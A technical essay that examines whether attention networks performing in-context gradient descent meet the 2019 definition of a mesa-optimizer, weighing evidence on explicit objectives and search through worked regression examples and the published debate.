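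The induction head is a less clear-cut alternative. Von Oswald and colleagues had suggested that it could be a special case of in-context gradient descent, and noted that one gradient step from zero amounts to a weighted average of known answers. Both descriptions can therefore fit the same single-step calculation. They differ over several layers, where gradient descent has to work on the prediction errors left by the previous step.

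### Language models

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that examples in a prompt affect a language model in much the same way as fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights further on those examples. As evidence, they reported that prompts and fine-tuning change the outputs of the attention layers in similar directions. Their claim is much bolder than the one about the number-pair networks, where gradient descent acts only on a small model of the pairs.

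Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same type of model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The main measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They found that the original calculation inflated this similarity because it rescaled the outputs before subtracting the model's output without examples, so even two random changes could score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets dropped from 0.187 to 0.102.

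They also ran the comparison on a model with random weights. This model has not learned to use examples, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learned optimizer. The table gives the corrected scores for five sets of text classification tasks.

| Dataset | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 |
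| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The trained model scored clearly higher only on CB. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, it did much better on SST5 (0.31 against 0.05) but slightly worse on MR and CB.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the gradient is calculated backwards from the final output. When they changed fine-tuning so that each layer used only information available at that point, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. As they explain, their criticism does not affect the results for small networks, because a gradient step on a small in-context model does not need information from later layers.

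Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, objected to both lines of work. They argued that the small networks were trained explicitly to learn from examples, whereas language models develop this ability from training on ordinary text, and that the hand-constructed weights have properties unlike those of real models. In their experiments with the language model LLaMa-7B, the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently, and the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

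More recent work starts with several candidate algorithms and looks for traces of them inside the model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, where each symbol depends on a hidden state that changes at random. Predicting these symbols well requires some estimate of the hidden state. No single algorithm matched the language models on all 75 versions of the task. Three families of algorithms came close, and one of them, linear n-gram predictors, is related to in-context gradient descent. These predictors multiply the last few symbols by a matrix of weights fitted to the sequence so far.

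Dai and colleagues then probed one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, they also intervened, replacing parts of the activations with values from another sequence and checking whether the prediction changed to match. In one version of the task, a probe could read the probabilities of the hidden states from the first three layers, but replacing the activations there did not steer the prediction. In another language model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe worked well but the interventions failed entirely. These results are a reason for caution about the earlier probes for targets and preconditioned inputs, which show that a network contains these quantities but not that later layers rely on them.

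Dai and colleagues compared two versions of the task in detail and found that, of the candidates in Qwen, the n-gram family's predictions had the strongest effect across the two. A probe could also read out the matrix of fitted weights, with low error in the earliest layers and towards the end, and higher error in the middle. They concluded that language models use "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations" rather than statistically optimal inference.

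This is the closest these studies come to finding in-context gradient descent in a language model, but it does not identify the update rule. The linear n-gram family includes predictors fitted by gradient descent and others fitted by ridge regression, which solves for the weights directly, so finding fitted weights with a probe does not by itself show which method produced them. The interventions replaced the predictions that follow from the weights, and the probes tested for predictions, hidden-state estimates and fitted parameters, but not for a loss.

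## Whether the objective is explicitly represented

The simplest attention networks follow an update rule that fits the in-context loss, but they contain neither the value of that loss nor a separate part that specifies it. Since the first results appeared, researchers have disagreed about whether such a network has an objective "explicitly represented within the system", as the 2019 definition requires.

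### The exchange of December 2022

The first paper by von Oswald and colleagues came out as a preprint in December 2022, and the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarized it in a forum post the same month. One commenter called the result strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another replied that most worries about optimizers concern objectives that depend on real-world consequences, and that these networks have no such objective. A third comment quoted the 2019 definition, which doesn't mention real-world consequences. On this view, the networks qualify because they perform gradient descent, an optimization algorithm, on squared error, an objective. The comment added that a stricter standard would also exclude ordinary training, since the process that adjusts a network's weights doesn't seek power either.

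A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist objected that the networks do not explicitly represent an objective. The objection distinguishes a program that accepts any function f and computes its derivative from one that computes a particular function g, which happens to be the derivative of something. If we give the first program absolute error instead of squared error, it returns a different gradient, but the second has no input for a new function. The attention layers are programs of the second kind. Somebody could probably build similar layers for absolute error, but those would only have a different g fixed in their weights.

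Nostalgebraist argues that the networks can be said to implement "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed procedure, but not to implement gradient descent and apply it to squared error. Without this distinction, in this view, calling something an optimizer is uninformative, because every program optimizes some function. We can always choose one that is highest when the program does whatever it does. Chan found much of this convincing and linked to the objection from his post, but he was unsure how easy it would have to be to change a network's objective for the network to count as an optimizer.

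Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed the problem of made-up objectives. They note that a bottle cap perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. They could assign a behavioral objective to a bottle cap without calling it an optimizer because their definition of an optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective. Without that requirement, made-up objectives would no longer be ruled out.

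### Does every program follow a gradient?

The vague claim that a program "optimizes some function" is indeed empty, because it is true of every program. Von Oswald and colleagues made the narrower claim that the networks follow the gradient of a function, and we can check mathematically whether every program does that too.

Any single step from a fixed starting point matches a step of gradient descent on some function. Suppose a program moves the weights from w₀ to w₀ + d. The function f(w) = −d·w has the gradient −d everywhere, so one step of gradient descent on f with a learning rate of 1 makes the same move. In the worked example, where the slope goes from 0 to 1, the function is −w. If we can choose a new function for every input, any rule for picking d counts as gradient descent. The one-layer result of von Oswald and colleagues avoids this problem only because they named the loss in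 advance and found that the same formula worked on thousands of tasks.

The charge fails once a rule has to cover many states. Such a rule assigns a move g(w) to every setting of the weights, and one loss L has to account for all of these moves. The Jacobian of the rule is a table that lists how much each part of the move changes when each weight changes. If g is the negative gradient of L, the entries of this table are second derivatives of L with their signs reversed. Second derivatives do not depend on the order in which we take them, so the table has to be symmetric: the effect of weight 1 on the move of weight 2 must equal the effect of weight 2 on the move of weight 1. The reverse also holds. If the Jacobian of a smooth rule is symmetric everywhere, we can recover the loss, apart from a constant, by adding up the moves along a straight line from the origin:

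L(w) = −∫₀¹ g(tw)·w dt

With only one weight, the Jacobian has a single entry and is always symmetric. Every continuous rule for changing that weight is therefore gradient descent on some loss, so calling the rule gradient descent is uninformative. With two weights, some rules are not gradient descent on any loss. For example, the rule that moves (w₁, w₂) in the direction (−w₂, w₁) drives the weights in a circle around the origin. Its Jacobian is not symmetric, because its off-diagonal entries are −1 and 1. No loss could fall all the way around the circle, because it would have to be lower than its starting value when the weights returned to where they began.

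Some update rules used in practice also fail to be gradients. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined a common update in reinforcement learning, which trains programs to collect rewards. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The exact gradient contains γ in two places, but many implementations leave one of them out. Nota and Thomas built a task with two decisions in which two entries in the update's matrix of derivatives differ by a factor of γ. These entries would be equal if the update were a gradient, so for any γ below 1 it is not the gradient of any function.

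The squared-error rule passes. Apart from the learning rate, its move is

g(w) = b − Aw

where b is the average of yᵢxᵢ and A is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. The Jacobian is −A. Each entry of A is the average product of two input numbers, and products don't depend on order, so the table is symmetric. Adding up the moves gives ½wᵀAw − b·w, which is the squared-error loss without its constant term. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) this is 1.25w² − 5w. Adding 5 gives the familiar losses of 5 at w = 0 and 1.25 at w = 1. An outsider who knows the whole rule can therefore work out the loss from it.

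Preconditioning usually breaks the symmetry. With the two inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), raising either weight by 1 lowers the other's move by 0.5, so the plain rule is symmetric. If a preconditioning matrix doubles every move of the second weight, raising the first weight by 1 lowers the second's move by 1, but raising the second by 1 still lowers the first's move by only 0.5. The preconditioned rule is therefore not the gradient, in the ordinary sense, of any function.

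It passes again if we measure distance differently, because which direction is steepest depends on how we measure the length of a step. If the squared length of a step is (Δw₁)² + (Δw₂)²/2 instead of (Δw₁)² + (Δw₂)², the preconditioned move is the direction of steepest descent on the original squared error. This works for any preconditioning matrix that is symmetric and positive, meaning that it never reverses a descent direction. GD++ passes without this change, because it builds its matrix from the same inputs that make up A. The matrix's product with A is therefore symmetric, and the rule is an ordinary gradient, though of a squared error that gives different directions different weights.

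Changing the measure of distance is reasonable, but only within limits. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, let the measure vary from one state to the next. They proved that, for small enough steps, any rule that lowers some loss can then be written as gradient descent on that loss. They mention in-context learning as one application, with the network's layers as the time steps. The circular rule still fails, since no fixed loss falls all the way around the circle. But they also extend the result to losses that change over time, and then no rule fails, because a loss that drops by one with each layer would fit any network.

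With a fixed loss and a fixed measure of distance, the claim excludes some attention networks that training can produce. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained a linear attention network with three identical layers on 4,000 randomly generated tasks to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. A standard method for this, temporal difference learning, moves the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The trained network's weights closely matched a construction that carries out this method step by step.

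If three states A, B and C follow one another in a cycle, and the method keeps a separate estimate for each, then the update to A's estimate depends on B's estimate, but the update to B's estimate does not depend on A's. The Jacobian of the updates is therefore not symmetric. Using a different fixed measure of distance would not turn the updates into gradient descent, because the estimates spiral towards their final values, which cannot happen in descent on a fixed quadratic loss. Wang and colleagues accordingly say that the method is not gradient descent. A stack of very similar layers therefore need not follow the gradient of squared error, so finding that one does is informative about that stack.

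Passing the test is still not the same as having an objective. Nota and Thomas point out that, under standard conditions, temporal difference learning reliably converges to a solution where a certain measure of error is zero. A rule can reach the minimum of a function without following its gradient.

All these calculations treat the slope w as the state, but the hand-built number-pair network never stores w. It stores the target entries of the pairs, e₁ and e₂. In the worked example, each layer subtracts 0.1(e₁ + 2e₂) from the first entry and twice as much from the second. This rule also has a symmetric Jacobian, but the function we recover from it is 0.05(e₁ + 2e₂)², which is not the squared error. For the entries 2 and −1, this function is zero and the layer changes nothing, because no line through the origin fits these targets better than a flat one. The squared-error loss is still (4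 + 1)/4 = 1.25. The network's arithmetic is therefore gradient descent on squared error only if we treat the slope as the state. In terms of the entries the network stores, it is gradient descent on a different function.

### Three losses with the same first step

Even if we rule out made-up functions and allow only losses that people use in practice, one step does not determine the objective. The squared error shares its first step with the alternative loss that Irie and Gershman list, which is the negative correlation between predictions and targets. It also shares its direction with the logistic loss, the standard choice for sorting examples into two classes labeled 1 and −1. The three are:

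- squared error: (1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²
- negative correlation: −(1/N) Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ)
- logistic loss: (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)))

For all three losses, the descent direction is a weighted sum of the inputs. For negative correlation, each input's weight is its target, yᵢ. For squared error, the weight is the prediction error, yᵢ − w·xᵢ, which equals the target when w = 0. For the logistic loss, it is the target multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. At w = 0 this number is ½ for every example, so the logistic step has the same direction as the other two and half their length, and doubling its learning rate makes all three steps identical.

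The table shows how the slope changes for the pairs (1, −1) and (2, 1), with a learning rate of 0.2 for the first two losses and 0.4 for the logistic loss.

| Loss | After step 1 | After step 2 | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Logistic loss | 0.1 | 0.175 | About 0.42 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Grows without limit |

Researchers attribute different objectives to the same kind of layer. Designers of new attention layers tend to choose correlation. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives linear attention from a gradient step on the negative product of prediction and target, and *FG²-GDN* (2026) calls this an "unbounded correlation objective". Both use squared error only for the delta rule, a different update that first subtracts what the stored matrix already predicts. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that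 a linear attention layer can take one gradient step on cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to any number of classes. With zero initial weights, the model gives every class the same probability, so the gradient contains a term that shifts all class scores equally. The final softmax cancels that term, leaving linear attention's sum of known answers weighted by dot products.

For a single layer, training does not settle which of the three losses is the in-context objective. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a layer of linear attention reaches the lowest possible training loss exactly when its implied linear model is ηXᵀy, the sum of the inputs weighted by their targets and scaled by a learning rate. All three losses share this first step, so the formula does not identify squared error as the in-context loss, though squared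 error is a natural choice because the layer was trained on it.

A second layer distinguishes the three objectives, because they weight the inputs differently once w is no longer zero. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that, for models that store a matrix, replacing squared error with an inner-product objective removes the prediction-error term, so the model keeps adding to the matrix. The hand-built stack follows squared error only because its first layer replaces the targets with prediction errors. If we restored the original targets before the second layer, the same weights would move the slope to 0.2 instead of 0.15, as they would if the objective were negative correlation. Each layer on its own takes a step on the correlation between the inputs and whatever numbers are in the target entries. Only the layers together descend on squared error, so no single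 layer can represent this objective.

The logistic loss needs a different kind of layer because its weights are not a linear function of the errors. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that softmax attention can supply one. Each layer of its construction takes a rescaled step along the gradient of the in-context logistic loss. Because the rescaling depends on the current weights, such a rule will generally fail the symmetry test under a fixed measure of distance, although most people would readily call it descent on the logistic loss. The test helps answer the charge of emptiness, but it is too strict to define gradient descent.

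Wang and colleagues found that what their trained networks learned depended on depth. The one-layer networks learned weights that leave out the estimate for the next state. Leaving it out doesn't change the result, because all estimates start at zero, so the calculation is identical to the first step of ordinary regression on the rewards. Networks with two, three or four layers always learned the full temporal difference rule. Someone who examined only the one-layer network could not have told whether it was performing the first step of temporal difference learning or of regression.

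### A regression program that never computes its loss

The best argument that the networks do have an explicit objective starts with a program that everybody would call an optimizer. A programmer wants to fit a line to some data, works out the gradient of squared error on paper, and types in only the result:

w ← w + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

The computer repeats this line a hundred times, but the code never states or computes the loss, which is squared error. Under nostalgebraist's distinction, this is a program of the second kind, with one derivative hard-coded. Yet any programmer would say that it fits a line by gradient descent, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers without excluding those with a hand-coded gradient. A stack of attention layers does the same arithmetic in a different order. If the program is an optimizer, it seems arbitrary to deny that the stack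 is one.

Even in a modern training program, plain gradient descent never uses the value of the loss. The software needs the formula for the loss to derive the gradient, but it could skip computing the value and the trained weights would be the same. Programmers print the value to see how training is going.

A footnote in the 2019 paper also supports a generous reading. It discusses Universal Planning Networks, which improve their plans by gradient descent while they run. Their designers built in this procedure using software that derives gradients automatically. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training alone might produce a similar network, "including the internal optimization steps", because other researchers had shown that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They do not say that a learned step would have to contain its loss in a form that someone could replace.

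The comparison shows that, in ordinary speech, we can say a system minimizes a loss even if it never computes the loss value. This doesn't establish that the objective is explicitly represented. When we say that the program minimizes squared error, we may be drawing on our knowledge that the programmer started from squared error and derived the line of code from it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) argues more generally that we can infer something about what a programmer knew from a rule in the program's code, but not whether the running system represents it. Someone who found the line of code without comments would have to reconstruct the loss from the update, as we did above. In a trained network, no programmer derived the update from a loss in the first place.

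The problem with this reply is that if the trained stack fails the explicit-objective criterion, so does the hand-written program, even though learning algorithms are the first example of optimizers in the 2019 paper. The definition's wording is narrower than the paper's list of examples. A defender of the label can appeal to the list and a critic to the wording, and further study of the networks would not resolve that conflict.

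A second argument comes from the 2024 version of the paper on next-item prediction. In it, von Oswald and colleagues describe token binding, in which the first layer pairs inputs with targets, as constructing a training set in context. They write that once this step is finished, "the mesa-objective function is defined".

This argument has some merit, since the pairing affects which loss the later layers reduce, and a linear probe can read the pairing out. But the pairs are only data and, like a table of measurements, can define an absolute-error loss just as well as a squared-error loss. The form of the later layers selects squared error. Elsewhere, the same paper says more cautiously that a layer can "implicitly represent" the in-context model in its activations, and a loss that measures how well an implicit model fits can hardly be more explicit than the model.

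### Four meanings of "explicitly represented"

Philosophers discussed a similar problem with chess programs long before transformers existed. Daniel Dennett reported a designer's criticism that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

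Cummins describes several ways such a habit could arise. While playing, the program might construct the goal of moving its queen, which would make the goal explicit even though the code never mentions queens. It might instead execute an instruction to bring out the queen early without representing that instruction. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it but doesn't represent a rule about stretching. The habit might also be a side effect. If the program considers its least valuable pieces first and accepts only aggressive moves, it may reject everything but queen moves in the opening.

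Cummins's example of a repair program is even closer to the attention layers. A novice who knows that an unplugged appliance won't start can infer that they should check the plug. An expert system may contain only the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", which gives the right action without the fact that justifies it. Cummins says the novice and the expert system will make different kinds of mistakes. The gradient formula is like the expert system's rule, and the loss is like the fact behind it. The layer overshot on the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 8) because it applies the formula without checking the loss.

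These distinctions suggest four things that "explicitly represented" could mean.

The strictest reading of the definition requires the network to compute the value of the loss during the forward pass. The hand-built layers do not do this, because they never multiply one error by another, and adding more layers of the same kind does not help. Full transformers also contain nonlinear parts that could square an error, so whether they compute the loss remains open until someone looks for it inside them.

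A more lenient reading requires only that a simple decoder could recover the loss from the activations. David Kirsh defended a similar idea in 1990, proposing that information is more explicit the less computation a system needs to extract it. For example, the number 5 is more explicit in the numeral "5" than in "the fifth root of 3125". By this standard the loss is fairly explicit, because a decoder only has to square the target entries of the pairs, add them up and divide by 2N. But the decoder can't be a linear probe, because reversing the sign of every error leaves the loss unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of the errors.

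This reading is far too broad. We can calculate the squared-error loss of 1.25 from the entries 1 and 2 that follow the first layer, but we can find the average absolute error of 1.5 or the largest error of 2 with even less effort. A decoder could also calculate the initial loss from the input before the network runs, or from the same numbers on a sheet of paper. Kirsh's proposal works better here than a simple decoder test because it concerns the computation that the system itself would have to perform. The hand-built layers cannot square an error, so they cannot compute the squared-error loss, even though we can easily extract it.

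A third reading requires a separate component that sets the objective, so that changing this component would make the rest of the system pursue a different objective. This reading is the closest to nostalgebraist's distinction. It also resembles the classical view of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, which Steiner (2005) summarizes and criticizes in *Mental Explicitness*. On that view, a system represents something explicitly if the structure of a distinct physical unit encodes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not require a system to represent all its rules this way. Some rules must be built in, because a system that had to read a rule before applying any rule could never begin. A system with a fixed update rule can therefore still meet this reading, provided that it represents its objective rather than merely having the objective built into how it works.

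In the attention layers, the objective is part of the update computation, since the same weights carry out the update and make it a gradient step on squared error. Scaling a matrix can raise the learning rate, but descent on absolute error would require the layer to replace each error with its sign, which no setting of the weights in a linear layer can do.

Steiner also warns against looking for representations only in one place. Neural networks can spread a piece of information over many units, and the same units can help store several pieces at once. Finding no single unit that holds the loss would therefore not prove much. The case against the attention layers is stronger because we know the complete formula for what they compute, and it contains no representation of the loss, whether concentrated or spread out.

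The weakest reading requires only that the objective be implicit in the form of the update. One layer doesn't meet this condition for any particular objective, because its single step fits all three losses equally well. Many layers do meet it, because their update rule covers many states and so lets us recover squared error and exclude the alternatives, provided we describe the state as a slope and, where there is preconditioning, choose a measure of distance that matches it.

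The definition says "explicitly", and a reading on which implicit objectives qualify makes that word redundant. One can defend this reading by appealing to the definition's purpose. In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their ultimate worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and that they do not know whether search is necessary for it. A stack of layers that reliably reduces squared error behaves coherently, however the loss is represented. But this is a reason to revise the definition's wording rather than to read it more loosely.

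The next table shows whether the hand-built linear layers explicitly represent the objective under each reading. For comparison, it includes the regression program with a typed-in gradient and an ordinary training program, which derives its gradient from a loss function in the code.

| What the system must do | One layer | Many layers | Typed-in gradient | Ordinary training program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
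| Compute the value of the loss | No | No | No | Usually |
| Allow a simple decoder to recover the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contain a separate component that sets the loss | No | No | No | Yes |
| Follow an update that implies a particular loss | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns for many layers and for the typed-in gradient are identical, so the comparison with the regression program holds to the extent that either both meet the definition or neither does. On the two readings where "explicitly" adds a requirement, neither does. An ordinary training program meets the definition because it contains its loss function as a replaceable part, and Hubinger and colleagues probably had this kind of learning algorithm in mind.

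## Whether the layers search over options

The 2019 definition also requires an optimizer to search a space of options. A stack of attention layers carries a single implied slope from layer to layer and updates it by a fixed formula, without comparing two slopes and keeping the better one. Plain gradient descent doesn't make such comparisons either, yet Hubinger and colleagues count it as search. The case for saying that a deep stack searches is therefore about as strong as the case for gradient descent, though it is very weak for a single layer.

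### Slopes and predictions as options

The options could be linear models or predictions for the new input. In the worked example, the first layer moves the slope from 0 to 1 and the prediction from 0 to 3, and the second moves them to 1.5 and 4.5. To search over either kind of option in the everyday sense, the network would have to generate candidates, evaluate them and select one.

The network cannot evaluate its predictions because it doesn't have the correct answer for the new input. In the construction as Ding and colleagues corrected it, the current prediction is only a running total. It doesn't affect what later layers add, because the test token contributes no key or value and its query depends only on its input. If we changed the prediction from 3 to 10 after the first layer, the second layer would still add 1.5 and the network would output 11.5.

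Slopes are better candidates for the options. The network never stores them, but after the first layer the target entries of the pairs hold the current slope's errors. The second layer's change depends on these errors, so altering them would alter the next slope. From the second layer on, the network therefore has feedback on its current slope, but as separate errors rather than a score.

The stack of layers still doesn't select among the slopes it computes. In the earlier overshooting example, with the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 8), the slope goes from 0 to 5 to −2.5, and the loss rises at each step, reaching about 126.6. A procedure that tried all three slopes and returned the best would return 0. The stack ends with −2.5, the worst of the three, because it can't go back to an earlier slope.

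### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work of Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski proposed dividing optimizers into selection processes and control processes. A selection process constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. It can construct any option in the space, its earlier choices don't change how good an option is, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one path, and every decision on it counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by what its sensors detect and cannot fly several routes to see which is best.

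A missile might even use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski isn't sure how real missiles work, but he suspects that such a missile would still steer by explicit formulas rather than by trying out routes in the model. If so, it would have no "goal" in the 2019 sense, even though it calculates how to reach an objective that its model represents. He reads the 2019 definition as covering only selection. He thinks this is not obviously the right choice, because it leaves out systems much more powerful than bottle caps, such as plants, which he compares to very complex thermostats.

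An attention layer also works by formula, turning prediction errors into a correction without considering alternatives. But the stack of layers is more like a selection process in two ways. First, a slope's loss doesn't depend on how the network reached it. Second, the intermediate slopes have no effect outside the network, because only the last prediction leaves it. Passing through a bad slope therefore uses up only a layer, while a missile that turns the wrong way loses time and fuel.

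Demski classes gradient descent as selection. Local search considers only small modifications of the current option, but he argues that all the other options remain available, and that the rule for choosing what to try next is like a controller inside the search. He also says selection can shade into control when evaluating an option takes too many resources, because the process can no longer filter options and has to produce a single one and try to make it good. This is a fair description of one attention layer. The layer moves the slope from 0 to 1, and the tokens of the pairs then contain the errors of the new slope, but no later layer uses them.

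Demski later applied the distinction to trained models in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planning algorithm, and he takes this to be the standard meaning of "mesa-optimizer". A mesa-controller is any trained system that effectively steers towards an objective, even if it uses thermostat-like rules or has memorized what works. Demski prefers the broader category for thinking about safety, because two equally effective systems are equally worrying whatever algorithm they run.

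Richard Ngo objected that this would include every highly competent system. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as a question-answering system that doesn't push the world in any particular direction, though he was unsure how to define this. That would probably also exclude the number-pair networks, which only output a number. A third category in the same post, mesa-learning, suits them better. It covers systems that learn how to learn when their developers only wanted them to learn, and Demski says that this "may or may not involve search". Transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence fit this description well.

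### Whether a direct solution is a search

Demski thinks "search" is a very ambiguous word, and he shows why by arranging strategies on a scale. The scale starts with brute force, which tries a large number of possibilities, followed by heuristic searches. Methods such as binary search and Newton's method come next. They exploit the structure of a problem but still go through possibilities one after another. Calculus is further along because it finds a solution directly, "with no iteration". The scale ends with decision trees and lookup tables. Demski declines to draw a line anywhere on it and would include all of these strategies.

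The worked example shows what a direct solution looks like. The loss, 1.25w² − 5w + 5, is lowest where its derivative, 2.5w − 5, is zero, which gives w = 2 without trying any slope. In terms of the data, the calculation divides the sum of the products of inputs and targets, 10, by the sum of the squared inputs, 5. (Von Oswald and colleagues later built an exact least-squares solver into an attention layer.)

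The table compares this solution with other ways of fitting the slope.

| Method | Slopes it reaches | Uses the errors of slopes it has reached? | Compares slopes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4, and keeping the best | 9 | Yes, to score them | Yes |
| Gradient descent that retries with a smaller step if the loss rises | As many as it needs | Yes | Yes |
| Ten attention layers | 10 | Yes, to calculate the next step | No |
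| One attention layer | 1 | No | No |
| Exact least squares | 1 | No | No |

The last two rows are identical, so it is hard to call one layer a search without also calling the exact solution one. The exact solution at least finds the best slope, whereas one layer usually undershoots or overshoots it.

Newton's method is another problem for the scale. It divides the gradient by the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. In the example, it moves the slope from w = 0 to 5/2.5 = 2. On squared error it always reaches the exact answer in one step, because it does essentially the same division as the direct solution. For these two pairs, an attention layer with a learning rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would also reach 2 in one step. One step of descent, one iteration of Newton's method and a direct solution can therefore give the same result on a given input, and the difference appears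 only on other inputs. For (3, 6) and (4, 8), the layer with the higher learning rate would move the slope to 10, while the other two methods would again give 2.

A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* similarly questioned whether the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control means much when many problems have exact solutions.

Informed people can disagree widely about what counts as search, as the discussion under the post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) shows. The post defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, and considers a process more "search-like" the more candidates it evaluates. Gradient descent is one of its central examples, and a thermostat is its central counterexample. Its author would not call Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, a search,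 because it computes the solution without evaluating any possibilities. Exact least squares comes down to solving linear equations, so it would not be a search either.

The post also describes a network that runs five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters before it acts. It considers this not very search-like, because the five steps would contribute only a tiny part of the optimization compared with whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. That reason is weaker for the regression networks, which fit models with only a few parameters. In the worked example, two steps remove about 94% of the loss. But by the post's definition, a stack of a few layers is still a very small search, since it goes through only one candidate per layer.

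One commenter rejected this definition altogether and described general search as a process that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. In this view, listing and evaluating possibilities is just one inefficient way to search, and gradient descent does almost none of its work by evaluating possibilities directly. It counts as search because it accepts so many different objectives. The attention layers also accept different problems, since each new set of pairs gives a different loss curve over the slopes, but all of these curves come from squared error on a linear model. The commenter excludes methods that are specific to a small number of problems, so a method for one kind of regression is at best a borderline case.

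### The argument from local search

The best reason to say that the stack searches comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, which counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, and gives gradient descent as an example of local search. If gradient descent on a network's weights searches through possible weights, then several steps of gradient descent on a slope search through possible slopes. The stack stores errors instead of the slope, but it goes through the same sequence of slopes as a program that stores them.

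Each layer moves one candidate along a fixed formula, no layer compares two candidates, and the number of layers fixes the number of steps in advance. A critic can argue that this is not search, but nearly all of it is also true of ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent keeps only one setting of the weights and accepts each step even if the loss has gone up, and programmers often choose the number of steps beforehand. They may also monitor the loss, lower the learning rate when progress stalls, or go back to an earlier version of the network. These practices involve comparing candidates, but they are additions to gradient descent. A critic who says the stack does not search because it makes no comparisons must say the same of plain gradient descent, and so reject the 2019 paper's first example of an optimizer.

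The reply is much more convincing for a single layer. Starting from a slope of zero, the layer only computes a weighted sum of the known answers, and if that counts as search, so does any weighted average. The layer doesn't test the slope this sum implies, and it has no second step that could respond to a test.

One could try to settle the matter by measuring optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest doing by counting how many times an optimizer halves the search space. In the worked example, every slope from 0 to 4 fits the two pairs at least as well as the starting slope of 0. After the first layer, only slopes from 1 to 3 fit at least as well as the current one, and after the second, only those from 1.5 to 2.5. Each layer halves the range, so by this measure it does one unit of optimization.

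But the measure doesn't depend on how a process narrows the range. An exact solution narrows it to a single slope in one step. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, raises a similar problem for definitions that equate optimizing with converging on a small target. An image classifier reduces a huge variety of possible images to a single label, layer by layer, yet this doesn't seem to be what people mean by mesa-optimization.

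### How vague "search" is

"Searching for Search" reports continued confusion about what search is, even after long thought about how to find it inside transformers. Most people agree that certain planning methods, such as the Monte Carlo tree search that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, are searches, but there is no such agreement about natural selection or stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent in training. According to the essay, all of these tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the set of solutions. A deep attention stack loosely follows this pattern if we count an implied slope as a candidate and its errors as an evaluation.

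Human search often doesn't follow the pattern, according to the essay. Chess players group pieces into familiar arrangements, and instead of listing possible moves, they may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with. A network might search in a similar way, over candidates that aren't solutions, and researchers who looked only for lists of candidate solutions would miss it. This is a good reason not to conclude that a large transformer isn't searching just because no candidates have been found. It doesn't apply to the small linear networks, because their complete formula is known.

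The essay also gives reasons to doubt that transformers would learn to search. The number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can take in sequence, and a layer cannot pass information back to itself. To use an evaluation procedure ten times, a network would have to learn it separately in ten places. The regression networks show that training can sometimes produce this kind of repetition. For example, the five-layer network that came close to GD++ had separate weights in every layer. But each step of GD++ takes only one attention layer, so it is far easier to repeat than a procedure for judging chess positions.

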